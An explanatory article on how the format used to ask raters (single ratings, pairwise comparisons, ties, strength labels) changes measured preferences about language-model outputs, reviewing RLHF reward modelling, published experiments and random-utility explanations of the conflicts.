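# Whether people's preferences about language-model outputs depend on how they are asked, and which preference a model should learn

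## How people are asked about model outputs, and what the answers are taken to mean

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting which words are likely to follow the words already written. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, in a stage called pre-training. The model can then imitate almost any kind of writing, including harmful and useless kinds, so developers train it further to give answers that people want. In part of this second stage, called post-training, developers show people some of the model's outputs, ask which are good, and adjust it to produce more like the ones they favour. These people are called raters, though technical papers also call them annotators or labellers.

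Developers may ask a rater to score a single answer from 1 to 7, or to pick the better of two answers shown side by side. Ratings and comparisons often conflict over which answer is better, and researchers disagree about what the conflict means and which preference, if any, a model should learn from it.

### From judgement to trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne 2026) divides it into four steps. First, raters rank several outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Second, where more than one rater judged the same output, developers combine the rankings, for instance by majority vote. Third, they use the results to build a reward model, a second model that scores outputs. Fourth, they adjust the language model by reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error, so that it produces high-scoring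 outputs more often. Some newer methods, of which direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best known, omit the reward model and adjust the language model directly on the comparisons.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) ran an early, small-scale experiment in *Peering Through Preferences*. They had Alpaca-7B, a small model of that year, write five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions. They then collected ratings and comparisons of these answers separately, from people and from an AI judge (a language model acting as a rater). Comparisons cost more to collect because five answers need five ratings but form ten pairs. The AI judge's 24,600 ratings cost $150, and its 46,500 comparisons cost $600. The 6,000 human judgements were too few to train on, so they used them for analysis and evaluation. They trained one reward model on the AI judge's ratings and another on its comparisons. Alpaca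 then wrote several answers to a question, and they used a reward model to select the highest-scoring answer as the output, instead of using reinforcement learning.

### The formats

The following questions illustrate the main ways of asking.

- Single rating: "How good is this answer, from 1 (low quality) to 7 (high quality)?"
- Comparison without ties: "Which of these two answers is better?"
- Comparison with ties: "Which of these two answers is better, or are they equally good?"
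- Comparison with strength: "Which answer is better, and is it significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better?"
- Best-and-worst choice: "Which of these four answers is the best, and which is the worst?" The two replies settle five of the six possible pairs and leave open only the order of the middle two.
- Thumbs up or down during use: "Was this answer helpful?" Here the person judging is the one who needed the answer, and sees it alone.
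- Willingness to pay: "What is the most you would pay to get answer A instead of answer B?" Economists ask such questions about goods that have no market price.

A rating measures how good an output is in absolute terms, but that is hard to judge for some tasks. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a poem about roses and a lake in the style of Shakespeare. Few people could say whether it deserves a 4 or a 5, but most could say which of two such poems they like better. A comparison, however, doesn't record how much better they like it.

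In their experiment, the label "equal" meant different things for human raters and for the AI judge. Human raters chose it when they judged neither answer to be better. The AI judge was asked about each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and the result was recorded as "equal" whenever its verdict flipped. Its "equal" labels therefore include cases where it had a definite verdict each time and the position of the answers decided it.

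Wording is also part of the format. In Coyne's examples, "Which best fits company policy?" asks the rater to apply the employer's standard. "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" asks for an estimate of what others believe, and a question about whether the system should be able to produce an output asks for something closer to a decision. Many real instructions don't specify which kind of judgment the rater should make. OpenAI told the raters of InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and a conscientious rater could have judged that by company policy, personal conviction or community standards. Raters who disagree may therefore have answered different questions.

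### One number behind every answer

To train a reward model, developers need a rule that connects raters' answers to scores. For comparisons the usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each output has a latent utility u, an unobserved number for how much people value it, and that the gap between two utilities fixes the chance that a rater picks one output over the other:

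P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

If the two utilities are equal, the chance that a rater prefers A is one half. If A's utility is higher by 1, the chance is about 73%, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. Under this model, raters will sometimes contradict one another or themselves, most often when two outputs are close in utility. Adding 10 to every utility changes no prediction, because the predictions depend only on the gaps between utilities.

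The reward model's score r is used in place of u. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(A) − r(B)) over all pairs in which a rater chose A over B, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). This adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices probable under the model.

Ratings require a different rule. Bansal and colleagues rescaled each rating to a number s between 0 and 1 and trained their reward model by regression, minimizing the squared error (σ(r(A)) − s)². Suppose the rescaling turns a 4 into 0.5 and a 5 into 0.67. The model should then give an output rated 4 a score of 0 and one rated 5 a score of about 0.69. If these scores were also Bradley-Terry utilities, raters who saw the two outputs together would choose the one rated 5 two-thirds of the time.

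Ratings and comparisons need not agree. Each rule assumes that every output has one number that exists before the question is asked, and that the answer reflects it with some noise. A developer who pools ratings and comparisons also assumes that both formats measure the same number, or at least put the outputs in the same order. Psychologists and economists call this procedure invariance, meaning that equivalent ways of asking reveal the same preference order. Random errors do not violate it, since they cancel out over enough answers. A violation occurs when the average rating favours A but most people choose B when shown both. No single u can reproduce both results, and the scores a reward model learns from the pooled data will depend on how many labels of each kind there are and how the loss weights them.

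A version of the assumption appears in mathematical form in work on ties and strength labels, which the simple Bradley-Terry loss cannot represent. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, point out that Meta's Llama team collected four levels of strength for Llama 3, then merged the top two and discarded every comparison with a weaker label. They propose keeping such data by giving each label a value: 1 for "A is better", 0.75 for "A is slightly better", 0.5 for a tie, 0.25 for "B is slightly better", and 0 for "B is better". Training on "A is better" pushes the two scores apart without limit, while "A is slightly better" sets a target gap of about 1.1, at which the predicted chance of choosing A is 75%.

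Liu and colleagues assume that the average label equals the share of the population that prefers A, whatever labels are on offer. Take a pair where 80% of people prefer A. If raters must choose, 80% should pick A. If they may also declare a tie, 60% might pick A and 40% the tie, and the average is still 0.8 when a tie counts as 0.5. It follows that every such format leads to the same reward model given unlimited data, and that finer labels only reduce the number of examples needed. Liu and colleagues liken the assumption to a contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox and their average guess was within a pound of it. The comparison requires an output to have a utility before anyone is asked about it, as the ox had a weight, and that is the point in dispute. Liu and colleagues acknowledge some of the difficulty in their practical advice. Raters cannot be expected to know that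 "slightly better" stands for 0.75, so they suggest that the guidelines define it as "75% of the population think this response is better", which asks raters to predict other people's preferences instead of reporting their own.

### Three things called "preference"

The word "preference" has at least three meanings in this literature. Suppose a rater compares two answers to a question about a medicine and picks a long, confident one that gives the wrong dose over a short, correct one.

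The click itself is a preference in the thinnest sense: an answer given, on one occasion, to one question. Datasets contain nothing else.

The click may reflect a lasting disposition, such as a liking for thorough answers, that would also appear on other days, with other pairs and under other formats. Latent utility is meant to represent this disposition. Economists in the revealed-preference tradition, which Paul Samuelson founded in 1938, infer a shopper's preferences from purchases in the same way. The inference is valid only if the disposition stays the same from one choice to the next. If it changes, each choice shows only what the person preferred at that moment.

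Philosophers and economists also describe an idealised preference, which is what a person would prefer if they were informed, reflective and free of errors in reasoning. If the rater were told about the dose, they would presumably want the model to write B.

A developer has to build differently depending on whether the goal is to learn clicks, dispositions or idealised preferences. To predict clicks, a reward model should take the format as one of its inputs, because the same person may answer differently when the format changes. To recover a disposition, the developer needs to ask repeatedly in several formats and have a way to separate what persists from the effects of how the question was asked. To learn idealised preferences, the developer should give raters more time, sources to check, and perhaps an expert's criticism of both answers. Developers usually collect clicks, model them as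 signs of a disposition, and present the trained model as one that acts on what people want. This does no harm when the three coincide, but conflicts between formats show that they cannot always coincide. The dispute is over which one a model should learn when they differ. Some writers argue that it should learn none of them, because they think preferences are not the right target.

A rater's answer may not express the rater's own preference. Coyne quotes the InstructGPT team's statement that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". When selecting raters, the team considered how often they agreed with its own judgements, using 75% agreement as a soft threshold. Raters chosen this way answer on the researchers' behalf, so when two of their answers disagree, the cause may be a poor guess about what the researchers wanted.

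### Where human judgements enter training in 2026

Post-training now uses other signals alongside human comparisons and ratings. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check an answer, and developers reward the model for passing the check. For open-ended tasks, many developers use rubrics. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes these as explicit criteria that an AI judge assesses one by one, after which a formula combines the results into a single reward. According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), rubrics and pairwise preferences are the two dominant forms of supervision where no automatic check exists.

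In NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the main stage of reinforcement learning uses automatically checkable rewards. A stage for software engineering follows, and then RLHF, which is meant to improve how the model follows instructions and interacts with users. Human raters don't have to see the outputs of the model being trained. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA reused existing human preference data and had an AI reward model compare every pair of new outputs. Human judgement influences the finished model through what the reward model learned from it.

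NVIDIA also mixed formats in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), whose reward model learned to predict both a ranking of two outputs and a helpfulness score for each. It is a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its verdict, and does not use the Bradley-Terry formula. It could in principle give output A the higher score but rank output B first. Reinforcement learning needs one number per output, so any such conflict must be resolved before that number is used in training.

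The companies behind the leading closed models disclose less. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback among its techniques. Later that year, Anthropic reported in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that crowd workers help improve its models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. According to the same card, post-training aims to produce an assistant that behaves in line with a constitution, Anthropic's written statement of the values it wants Claude to have. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, includes "human-preference data" in the post-training mix. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions user interactions with products such as ChatGPT and material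 that experienced professionals created, but does not state whether either includes preference judgements. None of these documents gives the wording or scale of the questions raters answer.

NVIDIA's most recent recipe shows that developers are still deciding which format to use, for AI judges as well as people. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026), the company added newly collected preference data and changed how its AI reward model judges outputs. The reward model now compares each output with a fixed answer from another company's model instead of comparing the outputs with one another. It also scores each output on separate criteria, and the average of those scores replaces a single overall score.

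## How often ratings and direct comparisons disagree

Bansal and colleagues found that ratings and comparisons of the same answers disagreed on nearly 60% of pairs. In most of these disagreements, one format favoured an answer and the other produced a tie. The two formats favoured opposite answers on about 14% of the pairs that people judged. Later studies in which the same people answered in both formats found closer agreement, but still plenty of conflict.

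### The 2023 experiment

Bansal and colleagues drew 500 pairs of answers at random from those their AI judge had already compared. The answers, all by Alpaca-7B, averaged about 50 words. The team recruited 26 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Thirteen of them rated the answers one at a time from 1 to 7. The other thirteen saw the answers in pairs and chose response A, response B or a tie, labelled "Equally Good/Bad (Use Sparingly)". The team asked both groups to weigh accuracy, coherence and harmlessness along with their own subjective judgement. Four people judged each item.

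The team then converted the ratings into verdicts on pairs. A 5 for A and a 4 for B counted as a preference for A, and a 5 for both counted as a tie. For each item they pooled three of the four judgements, taking the majority verdict for comparisons and the average, rounded to a whole number, for ratings. A pair counted as consistent only if both formats gave the same verdict (A, B or tie).

By this rule the two formats conflicted on 59.4% of the 500 pairs that people judged. For the AI judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, they conflicted on 58% of 42,000 pairs. (These rates follow from the paper's tables. Its introduction appears to swap them.) The tables also allow a finer breakdown:

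| Verdicts in the two formats | Human raters | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Both favour the same answer | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Both tie | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| One ties, the other favours an answer | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| They favour opposite answers (reversal) | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The human result did not depend much on which three of the four people the team pooled. Repeating the analysis with other random choices gave a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. This is a weak check because any two sets of three share at least two people, so it doesn't show how a new group would have answered.

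### Ties and reversals

In three-quarters of the conflicts between human ratings and human comparisons, only one of the two formats produced a tie. On 27.5% of all pairs, the ratings tied but the people comparing picked a winner, and on 17.5%, the ratings differed but the people comparing called a tie.

Ties arise differently in the two formats. In a comparison, someone has to choose the tie option, and here the label discouraged it. In ratings, people see one answer at a time, and a tie occurs when two answers end up with the same score. About 80% of the answers scored above 4, and people gave a large share of them a perfect 7, so two good answers often had little room to differ. Rounding also affects which pairs count as ties. Averages of 4.67 and 5.33 both become 5 and count as a tie, while averages of 4.33 and 4.67 become 4 and 5 and count as a preference, even though they are closer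 together.

A tie in the ratings barely predicts whether people will call the two answers equal when they see them together. In direct comparisons, people called 33% of the pairs with tied ratings a tie, compared with 30% of the pairs with different ratings. Much of the headline disagreement rate therefore arises because ties under one method are only loosely related to ties under the other.

Reversals are a more direct conflict, because training on one format would push the model towards A and training on the other would push it towards B. With 500 pairs, the sampling error on the 14.2% reversal rate is about three percentage points either way. Both formats produced a winner on 41.5% of pairs, and the winner was the same in 66% of those, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

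Ratings and comparisons favoured opposite answers somewhat more often when the two answers had similar ratings. The ratings differed by 1.28 points on average when the formats conflicted and by 1.58 when they agreed. If these gaps are between scores rounded to whole numbers, the smallest possible gap is 1, so at least 72% of the conflicting pairs were one point apart. People comparing the answers also disagreed with each other more on conflicting pairs. Length doesn't explain the conflicts, since ratings did not rise steadily with length and the answers people chose in comparisons were as long, on average, as the ones they rejected.

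To find out why the formats conflicted, Bansal and colleagues asked people to explain their judgements of another 50 pairs. One task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question using the word "peeling" and two characters, PersonX and PersonY. Neither answer contained a blank. The first was a short question about who was better at peeling oranges, and the second was a rambling story that gave away its own answer. Two of the three people who compared them chose the story, and one called the short question "kind of boring in comparison". The people who rated each answer on its own checked it against the instructions, and they gave the short question 4, 4 and 5 and the story 2, 1 and 2.

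Another reversal from the same sample looks much more like chance. The task was to write a question about how often an event happens, and both answers were decent. The first received ratings of 6, 7 and 5, and the second 7, 6 and 7. In the direct comparison, two of three people preferred the first. If one of those two had chosen the second, there would have been no reversal.

According to the paper's abstract, people rate denser answers higher but prefer accuracy when they compare answers. In the orange example, however, the denser answer won the comparison but got the lower ratings. These explanations show that people can apply different standards when rating and comparing, but not which standard they apply in each format.

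### Agreement beyond chance

The human formats gave the same verdict on 40.6% of pairs. Some of that agreement would have happened by luck, and Cohen's kappa is a standard way to correct for it. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, advise researchers to report scores of this kind instead of raw percentages, and recommend Cohen's kappa for the case of two annotators. Here the two formats take the place of the two annotators. The formula is

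κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the labels always match and 0 if they match only as often as chance would produce. Chance agreement is the rate at which the formats would match if each kept its overall mix of verdicts but had no connection with the other. The ratings tied on 40.8% of pairs, favoured the first answer on 29.1% and favoured the second on 30.0%. For comparisons the figures were 30.9%, 32.0% and 37.1%. Chance agreement is therefore

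0.408 × 0.309 + 0.291 × 0.320 + 0.300 × 0.371 ≈ 0.33

and kappa is (0.406 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or about 0.11. The formats covered only about a ninth of the distance from chance to perfect agreement. For GPT-3.5-Turbo the same calculation gives 0.06.

Plain kappa penalizes a tie against a preference as heavily as a reversal. Weighted kappa can penalize it less, and rises to 0.16 if a tie against a preference counts as half a reversal and to 0.20 if it counts as a quarter. Dropping every pair with a tie in either format raises plain kappa to 0.32. Coding the verdicts as 1 for the first answer, 0 for a tie and −1 for the second gives a correlation of about 0.20 between the two formats. All of these measures show only a weak relationship.

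### Different formats or different people

The main weakness of the experiment is that nobody worked in both formats. Thirteen people rated and thirteen others compared, so any disagreement between ratings and comparisons could come from differences between the two groups. If the second group cared more about style than the first, their judgments would have differed even if the format had no effect.

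Bansal and colleagues provide a partial check by measuring how well people agreed within the comparison format. They compared the fourth person's verdict on each pair with the majority verdict of the other three, giving one point for a match and half a point where only one side had declared a tie. The average score was 62.7%. The same rule gives a score of 63.1% between the two formats (40.6% for matches, plus half of the 45.0% where only one format produced a tie). On this measure, the ratings matched the comparisons about as well as another person's comparisons would have.

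The format may still have had an effect. A verdict pooled from three people should be steadier than one person's, so two pooled verdicts should agree better than a single verdict and a pooled one, but here both pairs agreed equally well. The scoring rule is also lenient enough that two unrelated formats would score about 56% with the observed mix of verdicts.

The ratings also varied a good deal between people. On average, the fourth rater differed from the rounded average of the other three by 1.08 points, not much less than the 1.28-point gap in the typical reversed pair. So in many reversals, the gap between the two ratings is about as large as the usual difference between one rater and the rest.

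In an appendix, Bansal and colleagues tried a third format, which showed both answers together, as in a comparison, but asked for a score from 1 to 7 for each, as in a rating. If the response scale caused the conflict, these joint scores should have matched the separate ones fairly well. They conflicted on 58% of 500 pairs, almost as often as the comparisons had. Bansal and colleagues concluded that people attend to different qualities when they see two answers together. The result suggests that the scale is not the main cause. But the 58% again includes ties, and the team did not collect a second round of separate ratings, which might also have conflicted with the first on more than half of the pairs.

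*Implicature in Interaction* (2025) tested whether users prefer answers that respond to what they imply as well as to what they literally ask. One group rated answers and, as in the earlier experiment, a new group then chose between pairs. In 67.6% of 290 choices, the new group picked the answer that took account of the implied meaning, which the ratings had also favored. But the researchers selected the pairs after seeing the ratings, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often the two formats agree in general.

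Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, collected labels for the same data several times, changing the format (rating answers singly or choosing between two) and the labellers (people or language models). Both changes affected the labels on individual items. Labels from different rounds were still correlated, and the overall level of agreement between labellers stayed much the same.

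Dsouza and Kovatchev also checked whether the same pairs divided people in both formats, as they should if some pairs are simply ambiguous. Very few did. Which pairs divided people depended largely on the format and on who was labelling. This is some evidence against the idea that formats conflict only because some answers are too close to call, which the smaller rating gaps in Bansal and colleagues' reversed pairs might suggest. Chance could explain part of the result, because it strongly affects which pairs look divided when only a few people judge each pair.

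### The same people in both formats

Ratings and direct comparisons agreed most closely when the same people gave both in a single sitting. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), raters saw a prompt with two answers, scored each answer on a five-point scale for helpfulness and other qualities, and then said which was better and by how much, with no option to declare a tie. The difference between the two helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the direction and strength of the preference.

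That figure is best treated as an upper limit. The second answer is not independent of the first, since someone who has just given A a 4 and B a 2 is unlikely to choose B. The processing also removed disagreement. Three to five people judged most pairs, and Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar preferences for each pair. They then discarded the 10% of pairs on which even those three differed widely. These steps raised a weighted kappa between raters from 0.49 to 0.84.

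Even under these conditions, people consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with the same helpfulness score. A five-point scale is too coarse to record every difference that people notice when they choose. A coarse scale probably also explains many of the pairs in the 2023 experiment where the ratings tied but the people comparing picked a winner. The headline figure counts those pairs as conflicts, although a coarse scale alone can produce them.

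### Evidence from translation

Newer studies compare formats more closely, using human judgments of machine translations, many of which were produced by language models. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had the same three professional translators judge each translation in three formats. In the first, the translators saw one translation at a time and marked the type and severity of each error, and a formula turned the marks into a score. The second used the same error marking but showed two translations side by side. The third also showed two translations but asked only which was better, on a scale from one being much better to the other being much better, with "about the same" in the middle.

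The formats differ in two respects, what is on the screen and what the translator has to do, so the results show roughly what each change costs. Averaged over Chinese to English and English to German, formats gave the same verdict on the following shares of pairs:

- 64% when only the display changed (separate against side-by-side error marking).
- 63% when only the task changed (side-by-side error marking against a direct choice).
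- 55% when both changed (separate error marking against a direct choice).

Agreement was about the same whichever change was made alone, and lower when both were made together. In Bansal and colleagues' appendix test, by contrast, changing the display alone produced almost as much conflict as changing both.

The two studies also differed in which method produced more ties. In Song and colleagues' data, ties were rarest when translators saw one translation at a time, at about 7% of pairs, and most common in the direct choice, at 16% to 19%. In the 2023 experiment, separate ratings tied more often than comparisons did. Two scores calculated from many error marks are rarely equal, while two rounded scores from 1 to 7 often are. The number of ties and the rate of exact agreement therefore depend on how fine the scale is as well as on what people think of the outputs. Exact agreement of 41% in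 one study and 55% in another doesn't show that the second group was more consistent.

Two features of the study probably lowered agreement. Song and colleagues deliberately paired translation systems of similar quality, which made the choices hard. They also took the separate error marking from a 2023 project but collected the side-by-side judgements in 2024, so some of the disagreement may come from changes in the translators' standards rather than from the format.

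Averaging over many sentences removed most of the conflict. Song and colleagues compared ten pairs of translation systems, and all three formats put nine of them in the same order. In the tenth, the direct choice favoured a different system from the other two formats, but not by a statistically significant margin. A developer who only wants to know which system is better on average may therefore get the same answer from any of the three formats. But reward models learn from individual verdicts, a large share of which changed from one format to another.

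In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators mark errors in translations and score each one from 0 to 100%. The researchers varied only the number of translations on the screen, from one to four. The translations came from nine machine systems and a professional human translator, and these ten ranked in broadly the same order in every layout. The human translator moved most, from fifth place when translations appeared one at a time to third when three or four appeared together. Their gap to the top-scoring system shrank from 4.9 points with one translation on screen to 1.9 with three and 1.4 with four.

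This could mean that people notice the strengths of a human translation more easily when they can compare it with other translations. But no translator scored the same document in two layouts, so the study can only compare average scores across layouts. It can't confirm this explanation for individual judgements or show how often a person's preference between two translations changed.

### What a repeat in the same format would add

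None of these studies shows how much of the disagreement comes from the change of format. To measure that, a study would also have to ask the same people the same question twice in the same format and use how often their answers differ as a baseline.

Suppose that everyone has one stable preference about each pair, and that each format measures it correctly 78% of the time, with independent errors. The two formats would agree when both are right or both are wrong, which would happen on 0.78² + 0.22², or about 66%, of the pairs where both produce a winner. This matches the rate in Bansal and colleagues' data. A second round of comparisons would also agree with the first on only about 66% of pairs, and the format would have no effect of its own.

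Suppose instead that people give the same verdict 95% of the time when asked again in the same format. Random error could then explain only a small part of the disagreement. The rest would have to come from the change of format or, in the 2023 experiment, from the use of different people for each format. The published table is equally consistent with this case and the previous one.

The first case is plausible. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people who repeated a comparison in a second session picked the same side 68.0% of the time. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Feng, Wang and colleagues found that people's verdicts on hard pairs were inconsistent about a third of the time when the order of the answers changed. These rates can't serve as the baseline for the experiments described here, because the people in those studies judged different answers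 under different conditions.

Song and colleagues came close to repeating a measurement for one system. Their translators marked errors in GPT-4's German translations twice in the side-by-side format, each time next to a different competitor, and the average scores were −0.29 and −0.31. Many individual verdicts could have changed without moving the average much, so this doesn't supply the missing baseline either.

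A proper test would have people repeat both the ratings and the comparisons after enough time to forget their first answers. The repeats would need to be pooled over the same number of people as the verdicts being compared. Repeating only the comparisons would not be enough, because people might be steady when comparing but erratic when rating. In that case, the ratings could produce most of the conflict by themselves, and averaging more of them would reduce it. If people were steady in both formats, more data would only make the conflict clearer.

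## The view that there is one preference, measured with error

The conflicts between formats may come only from noise, coarse scales and ties. On this view, a person values one of two answers more, and by the same amount in every format. A developer could then keep training on either format, or on both together, and would only need more data.

### Random utility

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model of this kind in 1927. Each thing a person judges makes an impression that varies from moment to moment around a fixed value, and the person picks whichever makes the stronger impression at the time. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, derived a closely related rule in 1959 from an axiom about choice probabilities. In the 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden used such models to predict how people would travel to work. Economists call the whole family random utility theory. In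 symbols, a person chooses A over B when

u(A) + e(A) > u(B) + e(B)

where u stays fixed and the error e changes with every judgement. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this is Thurstone's model. If they follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, it is the Bradley-Terry model, as *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proves. The standard reward model is therefore a random utility model, whether or not its developers think of it as one.

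The same work shows how one model can cover both ratings and comparisons. Its reward model gives each answer a probability for every score on a scale. A comparison is then modeled by drawing one score for each answer and seeing which is higher. The probabilities can have two peaks, so the model can represent raters who split into those who like an answer and those who don't.

### How much conflict noise can produce

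Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 0.4, and each judgement of an answer carries independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The noise in the difference between two judgements has a standard deviation of √2, so the chance that A comes out ahead is

Φ(0.4/√2) ≈ 0.61

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This holds for a comparison without ties and also for two separate ratings on a very fine scale. The two formats agree if both are right (0.61², or 37%) or both are wrong (0.39², or 15%). They disagree on the remaining 47.5% of occasions, although nobody's preference has changed. If A is better by 2, each format picks it 92% of the time and they disagree 14.5% of the time.

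Real ratings are whole numbers, and many comparisons allow ties. The last three columns of the table show the effect for two pairs of answers, one worth 5.0 and 5.4 and the other worth 4.0 and 6.0, assuming that one point on a seven-point scale equals one standard deviation of noise and that people declare a tie when two answers seem less than half a point apart.

| True gap | Conflict if both formats must pick a winner | Reversals with rounding and ties | Only one format ties | All conflict with rounding and ties |
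|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 47.5% | 25% | 39% | 64% |
| 2 | 14.5% | 7% | 19% | 26% |

Rounding and ties raise the total conflict but halve the reversals, because many of the weakest verdicts become ties. For the closer pair, total conflict is slightly above the 59% that Bansal and colleagues found between human ratings and comparisons.

The model can also explain why a tie in the ratings barely predicted a tie in the comparison in their data. In the model, each format ties on about 26% of occasions at a gap of 0.4 and 11% at a gap of 2. Most ties happen because noise brings two impressions together on one occasion, and the noise in the other format is separate, so it usually doesn't produce a tie there too.

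A simple version of the model fits the whole 2023 result closely. Bansal and colleagues observed tie rates of 41% for ratings and 31% for comparisons. If ties in one format are independent of ties in the other, and each format favours the better answer in 78% of the cases where it produces a winner, the formats should agree on a winner for 26.9% of pairs (27.3% in the data), both tie on 12.6% (13.3%), disagree because only one ties on 46.5% (45.0%) and pick opposite winners on 14.0% (14.2%). Most of this fit is automatic, since the tie rates and the 78% come from the same data, and only the share of double ties could have come out wrong.

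Strength labels fit the model too. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) treats "slightly better" and "significantly better" as neighbouring ranges of a latent difference and estimates the boundary between them from the data, so nobody has to decide in advance that "slightly better" means 75%. If every format is a coarse measurement of the same quantity, developers should keep the finest measurement they have. *Covariate-dependent Joint Modeling of Multivariate Ordinal Preferences* (2026) shows that where full ratings exist, Bradley-Terry uses only a coarsened version of them, and that a model of the full ratings predicts unseen ratings better.

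### What the view predicts

If conflicts are noise, they should cluster on close pairs. The 2023 data fit this: Bansal and colleagues found smaller rating gaps and more disagreement among raters on the conflicting pairs. GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings showed a weaker version of the same pattern. The average gap was 1.22 points where its two formats gave the same winner and 1.12 where they gave opposite winners.

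However, a systematic effect of the format would also produce reversals on close pairs. If comparisons always added half a point to the livelier answer, they would reverse a 0.3-point lead for the other answer but not a 2-point lead.

Averaging separates the two explanations better. At a true gap of 0.4, two formats disagree 47.5% of the time when each verdict rests on one judgement per answer, and 30% when each rests on the average of ten. With 25 judgements the rate is 14.5%, because averaging cuts the noise to a fifth and makes the gap as clear as a gap of 2 would be with single judgements. With 100 it is about 0.5%. Majority votes converge more slowly, since they discard the size of each perceived difference, but they have the same limit. If comparisons favour livelier answers, however, more judgements will make the reversal more consistent.

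Song and colleagues' rankings of translation systems matched closely across formats, which could mean that averaging over many sentences cancelled out the noise. But averaging would also cancel out a format effect that helped one system on some sentences and its rival on others. A cleaner test would average many judgements of the same pair of outputs in each format.

Third, the view predicts that if two formats are equally noisy, people should contradict themselves as often when asked twice in one format as when asked once in each. The studies above cannot check this without repeated judgements.

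### Errors that lean one way

Noise should also produce reversals in both directions. Economists have tested this with gambles, where they can calculate how many reversals of each kind to expect. Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, had 60 people make 90 decisions each and paid each person for one of them, picked at random. A typical pair of gambles was a 70% chance of $12 and a 25% chance of $40. People chose between the two and separately named the lowest price at which they would sell each. A reversal meant choosing one gamble but putting a higher price on the other.

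Collins and James fitted a model to each person's answers in which a fixed utility underlies both choosing and pricing, and errors depend on the gambles involved. The model predicted that people would choose the gamble with the likelier win but put a higher price on the one with the larger prize in 21% of cases, and do the opposite in 20%. The actual rates were 45% and 3%.

The predicted overall rate of conflict, 41%, was close to the observed 48%, so anyone who looked only at that rate could have concluded that noise explained most of the conflict. Studies of language-model outputs mostly report overall rates. In the 2023 data the reversals were fairly balanced (7.8% one way and 6.4% the other), but this is not evidence of noise, because the direction only records which answer was labelled "response 1". A useful test would compare the two answers in each pair on a feature such as length,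 density or accuracy, and check whether one format consistently favours the answer with more of it.

When Collins and James had people answer in probabilities instead of money, the noise model predicted reversals much better. In one version, people started with cash and named the chance of winning at which they would swap it for a gamble. Reversals fell to 27%, compared with the model's prediction of 33%. In another, people swapped one gamble for another, and about 16% reversed in each direction, as the model predicted. Collins and James conclude that answering in money caused the lopsided pattern and that noise explains the remaining reversals.

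This partly supports the idea of a stable utility, but two of their other results count against it. First, their estimates of a person's attitude to risk were uncorrelated across procedures, though a single utility should have produced similar estimates. How noisy the person was did carry over. Second, people answering in probabilities more often valued a plainly worse gamble above a better one, even though their answers matched their choices more closely, so two formats can agree well without either being accurate.

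Kraus and Kroll give an example of the same problem in labelling. Researchers who wanted high agreement about violence on television wrote such strict definitions that they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

One format may also be noisier than another. Schmidt and Hey (2004), in *Are Preference Reversals Errors*, asked people about gambles on five occasions, three with choices and two with prices. They classified a considerable fraction of the reversals as pricing errors, while errors in choice played only a minor part. Ratings of model outputs may likewise be noisier than comparisons. If comparisons picked the better answer 92% of the time and ratings only 61%, the two formats would still disagree 41% of the time, and the ratings would be wrong in nearly nine out of ten of those disagreements.

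### Whether practice uncovers the preference

One defence of stable preferences is that people make lopsided errors because they are inexperienced. The economist Charles Plott named this idea the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). Sugden (2024) summarises it in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* as the view that each person has coherent preferences, which their decisions don't necessarily reveal. People are open to various biases when a task is unfamiliar, but with enough incentive and experience they arrive at "considered choices" that reflect what they wanted all along. On this account, psychology explains only the departures from rational choice.

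The psychologist Daniel Kahneman objected in a published reply that accurate judgement needs explaining as much as error does. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur to judge distance, a cue that helps them on a clear day. This suggests that raters' mistakes and sound judgements may come from the same habits. Someone who takes detail as a sign of care will often be right, but will misjudge the detailed answer with the false dose. More practice at rating wouldn't necessarily remove the habit.

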